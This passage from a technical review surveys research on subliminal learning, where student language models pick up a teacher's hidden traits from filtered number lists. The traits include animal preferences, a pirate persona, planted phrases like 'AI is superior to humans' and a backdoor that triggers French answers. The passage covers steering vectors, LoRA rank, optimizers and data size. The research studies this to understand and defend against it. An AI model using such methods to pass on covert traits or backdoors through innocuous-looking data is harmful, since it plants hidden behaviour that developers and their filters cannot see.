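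The original model named the elephant in 17% of its answers. This rose to 80% when Long and Paulo masked the 27% of numbers that pushed hardest against elephants, and fell almost to zero when they masked the numbers that pushed hardest towards elephants. Masking numbers at random left it at 18–21%, about the same as training on all of them. Masking the numbers that pushed hardest against the chosen animal also raised the rate for cats from 2% to 54% and for wolves from 4% to 45%, but snakes, dragons and orangutans reached only 6–8%, and polar bears barely changed.

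The full dataset pushes the student both towards and away from elephants. These effects roughly cancel, and masking removes one of them. No teacher wrote the numbers, but the choice of what to mask depends on the animal, through the student's gradients. The experiment therefore shows that numbers alone can produce a preference in a student, but not that a prompted teacher's lists work the same way.

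The influence was spread over much of the data. Long and Paulo divided the numbers into ten groups, from those that pushed the student most strongly towards elephants to those that pushed it most strongly away, and masked one group at a time. The elephant rate rose steadily from 1% with the first group masked to 50% with the last. This is compatible with the finding that a few divergence tokens carry most of a teacher's signal, because a prompt changes the teacher's choice at only some positions, whereas masking can make use of any number that happens to affect the student.

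The estimates worked less well when Long and Paulo computed them before any training on random numbers. Masking the numbers estimated to weaken the preference for elephants then raised the rate only to about 25–28%, although masking those estimated to strengthen it still lowered the rate. Gradients change as a model trains, so estimates made before training may become outdated.

The method worked best in models that treat a number with several digits as one token. Such models can have a separate token for each of a thousand numbers, so there are more individual effects to select from than in models with tokens for only the ten digits. Long and Paulo call their results preliminary and do not know why the method works.

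### Adding noise to the shared weights

To test whether the link between numbers and animals is semantic, Hadley and Gultepe changed the model instead of the data. They added Gaussian noise to the weights of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, then used the same noisy copy of each model as both teacher and student. For each weight matrix they changed, the standard deviation of the noise was 10% of the matrix's own in Gemma and 15% in Llama, where they left the attention weights unchanged. These were the strongest settings at which the models could still follow instructions.

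If transfer depends on a semantic link, such as the association between cats and the number nine, noise should obscure the link and weaken transfer. If it instead depends on accidental connections in the weights, noise should add more of them and strengthen it. With noise, the increase in preference for the teacher's animal was 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama, averaged over ten random seeds. Llama students of prompted teachers already named the target animal almost every time without noise, so their preference had little room to increase.

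This is good evidence that accidental connections can carry a trait, but weaker evidence that they do so in an ordinary model. Adding noise may create a new route for the trait without showing which route the original model used. It also doesn't necessarily destroy semantic associations. The noisy models could still follow instructions, and their animal preferences had barely changed, so much of what they had learned from human text must have survived.

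Noise could also strengthen transfer of either kind. It may make a model less certain about its next number, which would give the prompt more influence over the lists, or it may make the student's weights change more during training. Hadley and Gultepe compared each student with the noisy model before training, rather than with a control student trained on numbers from an unprompted noisy teacher, so some of the gain could come from training on numbers in general.

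A more decisive test would give teacher and student different noise. The gain should disappear if it comes from shared accidental connections but remain if it comes from greater uncertainty in the teacher's numbers. Hadley and Gultepe list this test among the variants they did not run, and say their result does not establish that noise causes transfer in the original models.

Long and Paulo's masking experiments support a non-semantic link more directly. The numbers that worked best differed between models, even those trained by the same recipe with different seeds and data orders. If the link came from human associations with the numbers, largely the same numbers should favour an animal in models trained on the same text. But these experiments had no teacher, so they show only that the link is accidental on the student's side.

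Hadley and Gultepe's view that prompts about similar animals need not produce similar lists fits poorly with Zhao and Zhong's finding that students often acquire related traits. That pattern can still arise if the relation between the animals is meaningful but their link to particular digits is arbitrary. If a model represents lions and tigers in similar ways, it can produce similar digits for both, as long as small changes in the representation cause small changes in the digits.

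### Animal names in soft labels

Tang and colleagues measured how much transfer depends on the animal's name in soft labels. They fine-tuned Pythia teachers on documents that presented bears as the most popular animal. Students then wrote continuations of ordinary text and trained on the teacher's probabilities for these continuations. A filter removed texts that mentioned bears or used related words.

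In one version, the loss included only the teacher's ten most probable tokens at each position. The word "bear" was not among the 20 tokens that appeared most often in these top tens, but tokens related to bears appeared in them more than a hundred times as often as in the untuned model's top tens.

Keeping only 5 to 30 tokens per position transferred the preference more strongly than keeping the whole vocabulary. The form of the loss may partly explain this. If the teacher gives the ten kept tokens a combined probability of 80%, the loss is lowest when the student gives them 100%. The student's target for a kept token then rises from the teacher's 4%, for example, to 5%, so training exaggerates the teacher's preference wherever "bear" is among the ten.

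Tang and colleagues then removed 43 tokens from both models' outputs before computing the loss. These were the single-token spellings of ten animals, including plurals and capitalized forms. When teacher and student were both copies of Pythia-160M, transfer fell sharply but not to zero, so most of the transfer had depended on the animal names in the soft labels.

The remaining transfer may still have a semantic source. For example, "Bears" without a space before it takes two tokens, so it stayed in the loss, and Tang and colleagues could not rule out that other related words did too. The result also comes from three students of a single teacher, although the same pattern appeared with other animals, trees and colours.

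A comparison with a larger student suggests that related words are not the main source of the transfer that remains without the animal names. When a Pythia-160M teacher trained Pythia-410M students, there was almost no transfer once the names were removed. These students had responded more strongly than copies of Pythia-160M when the names were included, so they were not simply harder to influence. Words related to bears should have affected them too, which makes it more likely that the remaining transfer between copies of Pythia-160M came from connections specific to that model.

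## What changes inside the student model

A student's new weights affect its answers only through its activations, the numbers it computes while reading an input. In June 2026 Blank and colleagues proposed that the main change in those activations is the addition of a single steering vector, which the student copies from the teacher through the number lists. Other researchers have found the same kind of vector in some students but not in others.

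A language model represents each token it reads as a list of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that list. A steering vector is a list of the same length that an experimenter adds to the residual stream at one or more layers.

### A prompt as an average shift

To find the vector for a prompt such as "You love cats", Blank and colleagues gave the original model the same number requests twice, once after the cat prompt and once after a neutral prompt. They subtracted the second set of activations from the first and averaged over the requests $x$:

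$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \operatorname{mean}_x\big[h_0(\text{cat prompt}, x) - h_0(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big].$$

Here $h_0$ is the original model's residual stream at a chosen layer. Averaging cancels what varies from one request to the next and keeps what the prompt adds every time. For the student they held the prompt fixed and compared the two models:

$$v_{\text{student}} = \operatorname{mean}_x\big[h_S(\text{neutral prompt}, x) - h_0(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big].$$

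The cosine between the student's vector and the teacher's rose steadily during training, while for a control student it stayed at about 0.1. Some of this similarity could come from features that all trait prompts share. With the part common to all traits removed, each student's vector still matched its own teacher's and was usually close to perpendicular to the others.

Two aligned vectors could still be a by-product of whatever carries the trait. An experimenter can test whether a vector has a causal role by adding it to a model that lacks the trait, to see if it is sufficient, or by removing it from a model that has the trait, to see if it is necessary. Blank and colleagues ran both tests on both vectors in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B.

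| Vector | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's | Add it to the unprompted model while it writes the number lists | Students acquire the trait |
| Teacher's | Remove it from the prompted model while it writes the lists | Students acquire almost none of the trait |
| Student's | Add it to the original model while it answers questions | The model shows the trait |
| Student's | Reset it in the trained student | Over half of the trait behaviour disappears |

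Resetting a component differs slightly from removing it. Suppose the activation's component along the vector is 2 in the original model and 5 in the student. Resetting returns the student's component to 2, which undoes only what training changed. Removal would set it to 0, a value neither model ever produces, and might disrupt the student for unrelated reasons.

The results held when the teachers wrote code instead of numbers. They also held for a fine-tuned teacher, although its student named cats in only 19.2% of answers after nine passes over the data. Adding this student's vector to the original model reproduced 58% of the student's preference for cats, and subtracting the vector from the student removed over 80% of that preference.

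These tests show that the vector matters, but they show less clearly how much of the prompt's effect it captures. Blank and colleagues chose a layer and a strength separately for each test. In Qwen, for example, they added the teacher's vector at three times its measured length, which pushed the model further in that direction than the prompt does. A better measure is how well the original model predicts the teacher's numbers when the vector is added. Without any prompt, its average loss on the cat teacher's lists was 0.727 per token. The cat prompt lowered the loss by 0.141. Adding the vector at half strength, only at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, lowered it by 0.045, or 32% as much. Adding the vector at more positions might lower the loss further, but this evidence suggests that the vector does not capture a good part of a prompt's effect on the numbers.

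### How digits can teach a meaningful vector

The vector changes the model's output on every subject. Adding the cat vector makes "cat" more likely when the model is asked about favourite animals. It also slightly shifts the digits when the model is asked for numbers, which gives the lists a non-semantic signal that survives filtering. If the student can learn the vector from these shifts, it also acquires the vector's association with cats.

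An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose the cat vector raises two entries of the residual stream, $a$ and $b$, by 1 each, and the rest of the model works as follows:

- After an animal question, the logit of "cat" rises by $3a$.
- In one number context, the logit of 7 rises by $0.1(a+b)$.
- In another number context, the logit of 4 rises by $0.1(a-b)$.

The teacher's logit for 7 is then 0.2 higher in the first context, and its logit for 4 is unchanged in the second. A student could match the extra 7s with any $a$ and $b$ that add up to 2. The unchanged frequency of the 4s adds the constraint $a = b$, so both must be 1. The student has then recovered the whole vector from digits, and its odds of answering "cat" are about twenty times higher.

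The algebra behind Cloud and colleagues' theorem also works with activations in place of weights, so with squared error the student's first step can't move its activations away from the vector. Blank and colleagues checked the first step in Qwen. Compared with lists from an unprompted model, the cat teacher's lists gave a gradient that pushed the activations slightly but consistently along the cat vector. (They argue that only adaptive optimizers such as Adam amplify this push enough to matter, which other groups dispute.)

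If this account is right, a student can learn a vector that doesn't represent any trait. Blank and colleagues steered teachers with random vectors as well as with vectors for traits such as happiness and talking like a pirate, then trained students on the number lists the teachers produced. Every student's activations shifted along its teacher's vector, even when that vector was random. The students' behaviour changed in a recognizable way only when the vector had changed the teacher's behaviour in such a way. If a trait fails to transfer, the student may therefore have learned a vector with no visible effect.

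Prompted traits could also be broader than a favourite animal. Blank and colleagues print a selection of student answers. One student, trained on numbers from a teacher prompted to be a pirate, describes its typical day as "plundering, drinking, map-reading". Another, trained on numbers from a haiku-loving teacher, answers a question about rivers in verse.

### Teachers steered directly

When the teacher gets its trait from a prompt, the experimenter has to estimate the vector. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) avoided this by using a vector instead of a prompt. They trained the vector to make the model produce a chosen target, such as "owl" in answer to questions about its favourite animal, then added it at every token, across a band of layers, while the teacher wrote random three-digit numbers.

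The experiments covered four models, nine animals and eight phrases, including "AI is superior to humans" and "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple". In all four models, steered teachers passed on animal preferences more strongly than prompted teachers, and prompting had a meaningful effect only in Qwen2.5-7B. The students also gave the phrases higher probabilities than the controls did, though the probabilities remained fairly low.

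Morgulis and Hewitt subtracted the original model's activations from the student's at the last token of each question, then compared the average difference at each layer with the teacher's steering vector. The student's activations had shifted along that vector, most strongly around the layers where it had been applied to the teacher. When they started steering the teacher at a later layer, the student's shift also peaked at a later layer. When they subtracted the vector from the teacher's activations, the student's generally shifted the opposite way. The shift appeared on questions about the target, and also on requests for numbers and everyday questions, such as how to defrost a freezer.

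The location of the peak is informative because the student is trained only on digits. Many combinations of changes across layers could make those digits more likely, and training produced one that resembled the teacher's. One likely reason is that the simplest way to imitate a model with a vector added at certain layers is to add a similar vector at similar layers.

Morgulis and Hewitt then froze the original model and trained only a single vector, its strength and the range of layers that received it, to predict the steered teacher's numbers. The recovered vectors closely resembled the originals in most cases. In Qwen, the cosine similarity between the recovered and original vectors was 0.72 for cats and 0.97 for the phrase about AI, but only 0.16 for a phrase about the world ending. It was near zero when the numbers came from an unsteered model. Filtered digits can therefore specify a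 direction in the residual stream quite precisely. The result doesn't establish that a prompted teacher's digits do the same, and the method failed on data from prompted teachers in preliminary experiments.

### Where in the input the trait appears

In students of prompted teachers, the effect of subliminal learning depends on the prompt the student receives, and Nief and colleagues traced this to particular tokens. A fixed vector added everywhere should affect the student whatever the prompt.

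A LoRA correction normally applies to every token a model reads. Nief and colleagues switched it on and off at individual tokens while trained Qwen students answered questions about animals. These students had seen Qwen's default system prompt in every training example. Students of cat and eagle teachers showed most of the effect when the correction was active only at the token "Qwen" in that prompt, and very little when it was active everywhere except at that token.

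The effect came mainly from the feed-forward layers in the first half of the model. Feed-forward layers process each token separately, while attention layers carry information from one token to later ones. Nief and colleagues therefore suggest that the early layers add a signal at the token "Qwen", which attention then carries to later tokens. They tested this by copying the output of the student's early feed-forward layers into an untrained model under a ChatGPT prompt. The untrained model then showed the preference. The copying worked at many tokens, not just at a model's name, but it failed at the last token before the answer, presumably because no later token could receive the signal.

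This is compatible with a steering vector if the student adds the vector only in certain contexts, and LoRA's structure makes such an arrangement easy. The largest component of a LoRA correction has the form

$$\Delta h = \sigma\,(w \cdot h)\,u,$$

where $h$ is the input to the corrected matrix. The output always points along $u$, but its size depends on how well $h$ matches $w$. If the activations at "Qwen" match $w$ and those at other tokens don't, the student has a fixed vector with a switch. Nief and colleagues found that the largest component alone was enough for most of the effect at ranks below 64.

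Such a switch would explain why the preference often disappears under a different system prompt. At rank 32, students of wolf teachers named wolves in 50.4% of answers under the default prompt, which they had seen in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty system prompt. Students trained on the wolf teacher's numbers under a ChatGPT prompt named wolves at almost the same rate, 13.0%, when tested with an empty prompt, so the 12.9% is probably close to the model's ordinary rate in that setting and reflects no transfer.

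The words of the prompt matter more than their position. When Nief and colleagues moved the default prompt from the system message to the start of the user's question, the preference survived, and for owls it became stronger. Students trained with an empty system prompt could also acquire a preference, but the effect disappeared without the markers that separate the turns of a conversation, which were the only text common to training and testing.

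A familiar context isn't enough by itself, however. Training and testing under the ChatGPT prompt raised the rate for wolves to 97.9% at rank 8 but left the rates for cats and owls below 2% at every rank tested. Nief and colleagues suggest that a named entity such as "Qwen" usually anchors the effect, but their results for eagles fit this poorly. At rank 32, a nonsense system prompt gave 46.2%, compared with 21.1% for the default prompt. Why training attaches a preference to one piece of text and not another is still unknown.

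### Do students of prompted teachers learn a vector?

Hadley and Gultepe compared students of steered and prompted teachers, and concluded that only the students of steered teachers imitate a vector. They measured how training had changed each student's activations, averaged over the numbers in 512 lists. In the student of a teacher steered towards cats, the similarity between this change and the cat vector peaked sharply at the layer where the vector had been applied to the teacher. The student of a teacher given a cat prompt showed no such peak, only a slight similarity in the last layers, although its preference for cats was at least as strong.

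Researchers also converted the changes inside the student into words by finding the tokens whose output vectors most resembled them. When a Gemma teacher had been steered toward cats, its student's top tokens were all spellings of "cat". When the teacher had been prompted instead, the top tokens included "adorable" and "foxes", which at best hint at cats. For Llama students of prompted teachers, the top tokens were mostly meaningless.

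This seems to contradict Blank and colleagues, but the two groups measured different things.

| | Blank and colleagues | Hadley and Gultepe |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 2B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Vector they looked for in the student | The shift that the trait prompt causes on number requests | The activation after "Tell me about cats", minus the average for 55 animals |
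| Layers | The student's and teacher's shifts at the same layer, averaged over all layers | The student's shift at every layer, against a vector from layer 14 (Gemma) or 21 (Llama) |
| Tokens | The marker that opens the assistant's turn | The numbers in the reply |

The second row matters most. A prompt that tells a model to love cats and a request for information about cats may not shift the activations in the same direction, especially while the model is writing numbers. A student could therefore copy the prompt's shift accurately without its own shift resembling Hadley and Gultepe's cat vector. Measuring at the reply's numbers could also obscure the student's signal. If the student adds that signal at the prompt or at the markers between turns, as Nief and colleagues found in Qwen, it reaches the numbers only after attention has processed it. This first comparison is therefore weak evidence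 against a vector.

A second experiment by Hadley and Gultepe provides stronger evidence because it didn't depend on choosing the right vector in advance. They froze the model and trained a single vector at one layer to predict the teacher's numbers. The vector produced a stronger preference than ordinary LoRA training when the lists came from a steered teacher. It produced no reliable preference when they came from a prompted teacher, although LoRA students trained on the same lists acquired one. Morgulis and Hewitt's failure with prompted data is consistent with this result, even though their method allowed the range of layers to be selected during training.

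Both failed attempts trained a vector from the numbers alone. Blank and colleagues instead extracted theirs from a student that had already learned the trait through LoRA, so a useful vector may exist even if direct training doesn't find it. Morgulis and Hewitt also added their vector at every token, whereas a prompt affects different tokens differently. A better test, which none of these groups reports, would be to train a vector on a prompted teacher's numbers, adding it only at the tokens common to every prompt.

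Differences between models may also play a part. The two groups' studies come closest to overlapping on Llama 3.1 8B, where Blank and colleagues found that a vector carried a preference for tigers. But in that experiment the teacher paraphrased ordinary text instead of writing numbers, and paraphrases can carry meaning that a filter misses.

Most plausibly, a prompt has several effects, and its average shift is the one most responsible for the trait. The 32% figure for the cat prompt fits this, as does the part of the trait that remains after the vector is reset in the student. Blank and colleagues themselves say that the vector doesn't account for everything. Hadley and Gultepe are probably right that number lists reflect both how the experimenter biased the teacher and what they biased it towards. Their results rule out a constant vector for the animal as the full explanation, but they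 don't rule out a shift that depends on context.

### Steerability and the strength of the teacher

If students learn the teacher's vector, a trait should transfer only when its vector can produce the trait. Blank and colleagues tested this with 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B. For each animal, they measured how often the original model named it when steered with the teacher's vector, and how often a trained student named it. The rank correlation between the two rates was 0.752.

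The correlation supports the theory, but there is another possible explanation: a model may be easier to push towards some animals than others, whatever the method. Those animals would score well under both steering and training, even if training worked through a different mechanism. The prediction also depends on the training settings, since frogs and rabbits, which failed both tests here, transferred in Feng and colleagues' experiments.

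Tang and colleagues varied the teacher instead of the animal. They fine-tuned 102 versions of Pythia-160M to prefer dogs, extracted a vector from each, and measured how strongly it steered the original model. Steerability again correlated with transfer, at 0.796. But the teacher's preference for dogs, which is much easier to measure, correlated at 0.859 and explained 73.8% of the variation in the ranking of students. Adding steerability to the prediction raised that by only 0.3 percentage points.

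Steerability was therefore almost useless for predicting transfer in this setting, but the result is much weaker as evidence against a vector. If fine-tuning gives a teacher its preference through a vector, a stronger vector produces both a stronger preference and more transfer. Holding the preference constant would then also remove most of the variation in the vector, so steerability would add little even if the vector carried the whole trait. Both measures were also close to their maximum for most teachers. Sixty of the 102 teachers gave "dog" a probability above 99%, yet their students' probabilities ranged from 4% to 97%, and neither measure explains most of that spread.

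Blank and colleagues' evidence comes mainly from preferences and manners of speaking, which a single steering vector can plausibly produce. Dubiński and colleagues tested skills, which are a harder case. They optimized a steering vector at one layer of their model and compared the steered model with students that had learned to count letters or to predict a random network's outputs. The steered model came close to the students, and sometimes did better, on the kinds of input used to train the teachers, but it did worse on other inputs. On letter counts from 11 to 15, which the teacher's training had left out, the best counting student was right 11.1% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the original model and 0% for the steered model. The steered model also predicted the random network's outputs less well than the student did on inputs between the whole numbers used in training. One vector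 at one layer therefore didn't reproduce everything these students had learned, though vectors at several layers might narrow the gap.

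## How adapters, optimizers and the amount of data affect transfer

Most of the language-model students described so far were trained with LoRA and the Adam optimizer. In June 2026, Nief and colleagues reported that subliminal learning disappears under full fine-tuning and called it a LoRA artifact, while Blank and colleagues reported that it also needs an adaptive optimizer such as Adam. Later experiments produced transfer without LoRA and without Adam, though often only with much more data or a stronger signal from the teacher.

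### The inverted U and the learning rate

Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B students on 10,000 number lists at ranks from 1 to 512, all with the same learning rate. Transfer rose and then fell as the rank increased.

| Share of answers naming the animal | Untrained | Rank 1 | Rank 8 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 15.4% | 39.0% | 10.6% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
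| Owl | 1.3% | 0.6% | 10.9% | 21.4% | 2.1% | 0.9% |

They suggest that a student can match its teacher's digits either by learning the digit frequencies directly or by acquiring the preference that produced them. Training would lead the student to acquire the preference only at some adapter ranks. If so, subliminal learning would pose little risk for a developer who trains all the weights.

Using the same learning rate for every rank distorts the left half of this curve. In these experiments $\alpha$ equals $r$, so the LoRA correction is $BA$, a sum of $r$ terms. Adam moves the entries of each term by roughly the same amount per step, so at a fixed learning rate a rank-1 student changes much less than a rank-64 student. In November 2026, Feng and colleagues reproduced the inverted U at the original learning rate, then tuned the rate separately for each rank. The lowest ranks needed much higher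 rates, and once they had them, they transferred the preference best. With tuned rates, transfer fell steadily as rank rose from 1 to 256 for cats, owls, dogs and dolphins. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat teacher, a rank-1 student named cats in 87% of answers, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

On datasets of this size, rank-256 and fully fine-tuned students acquired little of the preference at any learning rate that Feng and colleagues tried. The right half of the curve and the original observation about full fine-tuning were therefore correct for small datasets.

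The 87% comes from the learning rate that produced the most transfer, whereas a developer would normally choose the rate that gives the best predictions on held-out data. With the rate chosen that way, transfer still fell as rank increased for cats and dolphins, but owl and dog students acquired little of the trait at any rank. Ordinary tuning may therefore avoid some of the transfer that occurs when the learning rate is chosen to maximize it.

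### New examples and repeated ones

With 500,000 different lists, students acquired a strong cat preference at every LoRA rank tested and under full fine-tuning. Other animals needed even more data under full fine-tuning. The dog preference appeared only with a million lists, and an owl student trained on the same number reached a rate of 86%. Subliminal learning in Qwen therefore does not require LoRA, but LoRA greatly reduces the data needed.

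A larger dataset also means more training steps. One pass over 500,000 lists takes about 7,600 steps, compared with about 780 for two passes over 25,800. To separate the effect of more data from that of more steps, Feng and colleagues trained students on the same 10,000 lists for 40 passes, or about 6,000 steps. The students memorized the lists within a few passes and soon stopped improving on new ones. Their preference for cats kept rising slowly, but at the higher ranks it never reached the level that 25,800 different lists produced in two passes.

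An invented example shows why new lists might do what repeated ones can't. Suppose a student has to raise its output by 1 on each of $N$ lists. It has one shared weight that affects every list, but only by $s = 0.01$ per unit. It also has $N$ private weights, each of which affects a single list by 1 per unit. Changing the shared weight is like acquiring a preference, and changing the private weights is like memorizing. Many combinations fit the data perfectly. In a linear model like this one, plain gradient descent from zero finds the combination with the smallest sum of squares, in which the shared weight supplies a fraction

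$$\frac{N s^2}{1 + N s^2}$$

of the required change. That is 9% for 1,000 lists, 50% for 10,000 and 91% for 100,000. Each new list makes memorizing more expensive, because it needs another private weight, while the shared weight helps with all of them at once. A repeated list needs no new weight, so it leaves the fraction unchanged.

### Penalties and the simplicity hypothesis

Feng and colleagues see low rank and additional data as two forms of regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its training data in needlessly complicated ways. They hypothesize that regularization strengthens subliminal learning because it favours simple changes over memorizing thousands of details, and a general preference for cats is a simple change that slightly improves the prediction of every list. This is surprising because developers often use regularization to limit the side effects of fine-tuning.

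If this is right, other kinds of regularization should also help a high-rank student. Feng and colleagues tested two penalties on the entries of $A$ and $B$. After each training step, the L2 penalty shrinks every entry by the same proportion, and the L1 penalty moves every entry towards zero by the same amount. With 10,000 lists and no penalty, a rank-128 student named cats in 0% of answers. The rate rose to 78% with L2 and 80% with L1, compared with 62% for a rank-8 student without a penalty. Rank-256 students responded similarly. These are the best results from a search over penalty strengths, but for each combination of rank and penalty, they repeated the best setting with two more seeds.

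LoRA's factorization helps explain the L2 result. Many pairs of $A$ and $B$ give the same product, and the smallest possible sum of their squared entries is twice the sum of the product's singular values, which measure the strengths of its separate directions. An L2 penalty on $A$ and $B$ therefore pushes the correction towards few directions, even when the rank allows many. In the rank-256 student trained with L2, one direction per matrix accounted for 83% of the correction's squared size, and keeping only that direction in each matrix preserved the whole preference.

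When Gemma 3 4B students trained on a teacher's filtered answers to everyday instructions instead of number lists, they still picked up its preference for the United Kingdom, Catholicism or Ronald Reagan more strongly with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. This was true at every LoRA rank, though rank mattered less than it did with number lists.

### What would count against it

The hypothesis needs a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on how well a trait transfers, or it could explain any result. One option is to count how many of the strongest directions in a fine-tuned teacher's weight change must be kept to preserve the trait. A trait that needs many directions should then transfer best at a higher rank than one that needs only one or two. The hypothesis would be doubtful if complex traits consistently transferred best at rank 1, or if simple ones transferred best at high ranks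 after tuning.

Feng and colleagues made a first attempt to test this prediction with two traits that Dubiński and colleagues had studied. The backdoor that triggers answers in French needed about three directions in the teacher by the most sensitive measure, and it transferred best at ranks 3 to 8. It did not transfer under full fine-tuning at any learning rate, although those students matched the teacher's probabilities as closely as the LoRA students did. These results fit the prediction, as does the digit classifier, where the best student rank followed the teacher's. But the only backdoor teacher was trained with a rank-8 adapter, and the rank of that adapter could explain the results instead. For the letter-counting skill, transfer showed no clear trend between ranks 1 and 128.

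Other results from the same experiments fit the hypothesis less well. A student that trained all its weights on a million lists from an owl teacher named owls in 86% of answers, but its weight change was spread over almost 2,000 directions per matrix. Transfer therefore doesn't require a change that is simple in the sense of low rank. The change still had a simple component, since its two strongest directions, scaled up to the size of the whole change, led the model to name owls in 77% of answers.

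The simplicity explanation has a more serious problem. If acquiring the preference is the simplest way to capture how the teacher writes numbers, the students that best predict new lists should have it, but owl and dog students trained at the learning rates with the lowest held-out loss mostly did not. In the repetition experiment, students' preference for cats also kept growing after they had stopped getting better at predicting new lists. Regularization clearly increases transfer in these experiments, but simplicity has been only partly tested as the reason.

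### Why plain gradient descent often fails

Cloud and colleagues' theorem assumes plain gradient descent, yet in language models this is the method that Blank and colleagues found didn't work. Adam's rescaling depends on the usual size of each weight's gradients:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i} + \epsilon}.$$

Here $m_i$ is a running average of weight $i$'s gradient, $v_i$ is a running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose one weight's gradient jumps between 100 and −100 while another's is always 0.1. Under plain gradient descent, the first weight moves a thousand times as far per step. A learning rate low enough to keep it stable leaves the second almost still. Under Adam, the second weight moves steadily by about $\eta$ per step, while the first barely moves because its gradients cancel in $m_i$.

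Blank and colleagues found a similar imbalance in LoRA students. A small fraction of the LoRA weights have gradients so large that they overwhelm the slight push along the cat vector. Plain gradient descent did not produce the cat preference even when the learning rate was raised until its training loss matched Adam's.

To test the explanation, they set the tenth of the weights with the largest gradients to zero and kept them there. They trained the rest with a single learning rate, which is in effect plain gradient descent, and the student acquired the trait. This supports the explanation that a few disruptive weights were the problem, but it also shows that a student can acquire the trait without Adam if something else keeps those weights under control.

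Other groups obtained transfer with plain gradient descent on all the LoRA weights. Morgulis and Hewitt used steered teachers and, for Qwen, a learning rate 1,500 times as high as Adam's. With prompted teachers, Feng and colleagues needed both a very high learning rate and more data. After about 4,500 steps, a rank-8 student acquired the cat preference from 100,000 different lists, but not from 10,000 lists repeated 30 times. Training with Adam did produce the preference from the repeated lists, so an adaptive optimizer makes transfer easier but isn't essential.

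Researchers still disagree about plain gradient descent. Nief and colleagues report that it worked about as well as Adam with datasets of only 10,000 lists, but Blank and colleagues tried to replicate this with the same settings and failed.

### Full fine-tuning on small datasets

Tang and colleagues removed both LoRA and Adam. They fine-tuned Pythia-160M teachers to prefer dogs or lions, then trained students on 10,000 lists for 20 passes, using plain gradient descent on all the weights. The preference still transferred, although plain gradient descent again needed a much higher learning rate than Adam.

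This is the clearest evidence that neither method is necessary. It also limits what Feng and colleagues' results imply about data, because their fully fine-tuned Qwen students needed hundreds of thousands of different lists, while these students needed only 10,000. Either of two differences could explain this gap: Pythia-160M is far smaller than Qwen2.5-7B, and its teachers acquired their preference through fine-tuning instead of a prompt.

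Transfer also needs less data when the teacher is steered. Morgulis and Hewitt got transfer from 10,000 lists using full fine-tuning with Adam. Feng and colleagues repeated this in Qwen and found that, with steered teachers, transfer was about equally strong at every adapter rank from 1 to 256. Full fine-tuning gave weaker transfer for owls and cats but about the same for dogs. Blank and colleagues saw no transfer from prompted teachers under full fine-tuning, but traits such as talking like a pirate did transfer when the teacher was steered and the dataset had 100,000 lists.

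A stronger signal would have this effect in the example with shared and private weights. If the shared weight affects each list by 0.05 instead of 0.01, its share of the change for 10,000 lists rises from 50% to 96%. The student then memorizes little, so restricting its rank makes little difference.

### The conflict over Llama 3.1 8B

Nief and colleagues saw almost no transfer in Llama 3.1 8B at any LoRA rank, while in Hadley and Gultepe's experiments, students trained on data from prompted teachers named the target animal almost every time. Both groups used number lists, LoRA, the AdamW version of Adam and similar trait prompts, but their training schedules were very different.

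| | Nief and colleagues | Hadley and Gultepe |
|---|---|---|
| Different lists | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Passes over the data | 3 | 2 |
| Lists per training step | 66 | 12 |
| Training steps | About 455 | 5,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| LoRA rank | Several | 8 |
| Transfer | Almost none | Almost complete |

Hadley and Gultepe's students took eleven times as many steps at half the learning rate. If we ignore changes in the learning rate during training, their weights could move about five and a half times as far. They were also trained on three times as many different lists, which should help transfer, judging by Feng and colleagues' results in Qwen.

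Hadley and Gultepe searched for settings that worked for each combination of model and teacher, whereas Nief and colleagues varied the rank in Llama but list only one learning rate. Using a single learning rate hid transfer at low ranks in Qwen, so Nief and colleagues' result is weak evidence that Llama resists subliminal learning.

Differences in measurement are unlikely to explain the conflict. Hadley and Gultepe did not use control students as their baseline, but the general effects of training on numbers could not make one student name cats almost every time and another name owls.

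Blank and colleagues also found transfer in Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA and Adam. Their standard recipe uses only 10,000 lists, but its $\alpha$ of 32 at rank 8 multiplies the LoRA correction by four, whereas Nief and colleagues multiplied theirs by one. If Blank and colleagues used this recipe for Llama, transfer does not require 30,000 lists, and the unsuccessful students more likely failed because their weights changed too little. Morgulis and Hewitt's failure with prompted teachers in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B also fits this explanation, since those students trained for only about 670 steps.

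Swapping the training schedules between the datasets would settle whether the schedule or the data explains the difference. If the lists that failed to transfer a preference in 455 steps succeeded in 5,000, the schedule would be responsible, but if they still failed, the difference would have to lie in the lists themselves. None of these groups reports this experiment.

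## Whether teacher and student must share a base model

According to Feng and colleagues, Cloud and colleagues claimed that transfer through numbers requires a shared base model. The earliest evidence was that transfer failed between model families, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen. These failures are hard to interpret because poorly chosen training settings can hide transfer whether or not teacher and student share a base model. Schrodi and colleagues later reported a few modest cases of transfer through numbers between different models, and Feng and colleagues also found such transfer, though it was weak.

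Blank and colleagues attribute the failures to the model-specific effects of steering vectors. A student from another model family could learn to imitate the digits produced by a teacher that prefers cats without coming to like cats any more itself.

To test this, they extracted vectors for four animals and six emotions from Qwen2.5-7B and again from OLMo-3-7B. They then checked whether adding a model's own vector helped it predict text that either model had written under the same trait. If $\ell_0$ is the model's average loss on the text without the vector and $\ell_v$ its loss with the vector, the improvement is

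$$\frac{\ell_0 - \ell_v}{\ell_0}.$$

The vectors reliably helped each model predict its own text, but OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. The vectors helped in every combination of the Instruct and Think versions of OLMo-3-7B, which are much more closely related than OLMo and Qwen.

These results fit the explanation only in part. OLMo's vectors also failed to help predict Qwen's unfiltered text about the traits, where a vector for cats should be useful whichever model wrote the text. The method may therefore be too insensitive to detect what the two families have in common. The test also measured prediction rather than learning, since Blank and colleagues did not train a student on the other model's numbers.

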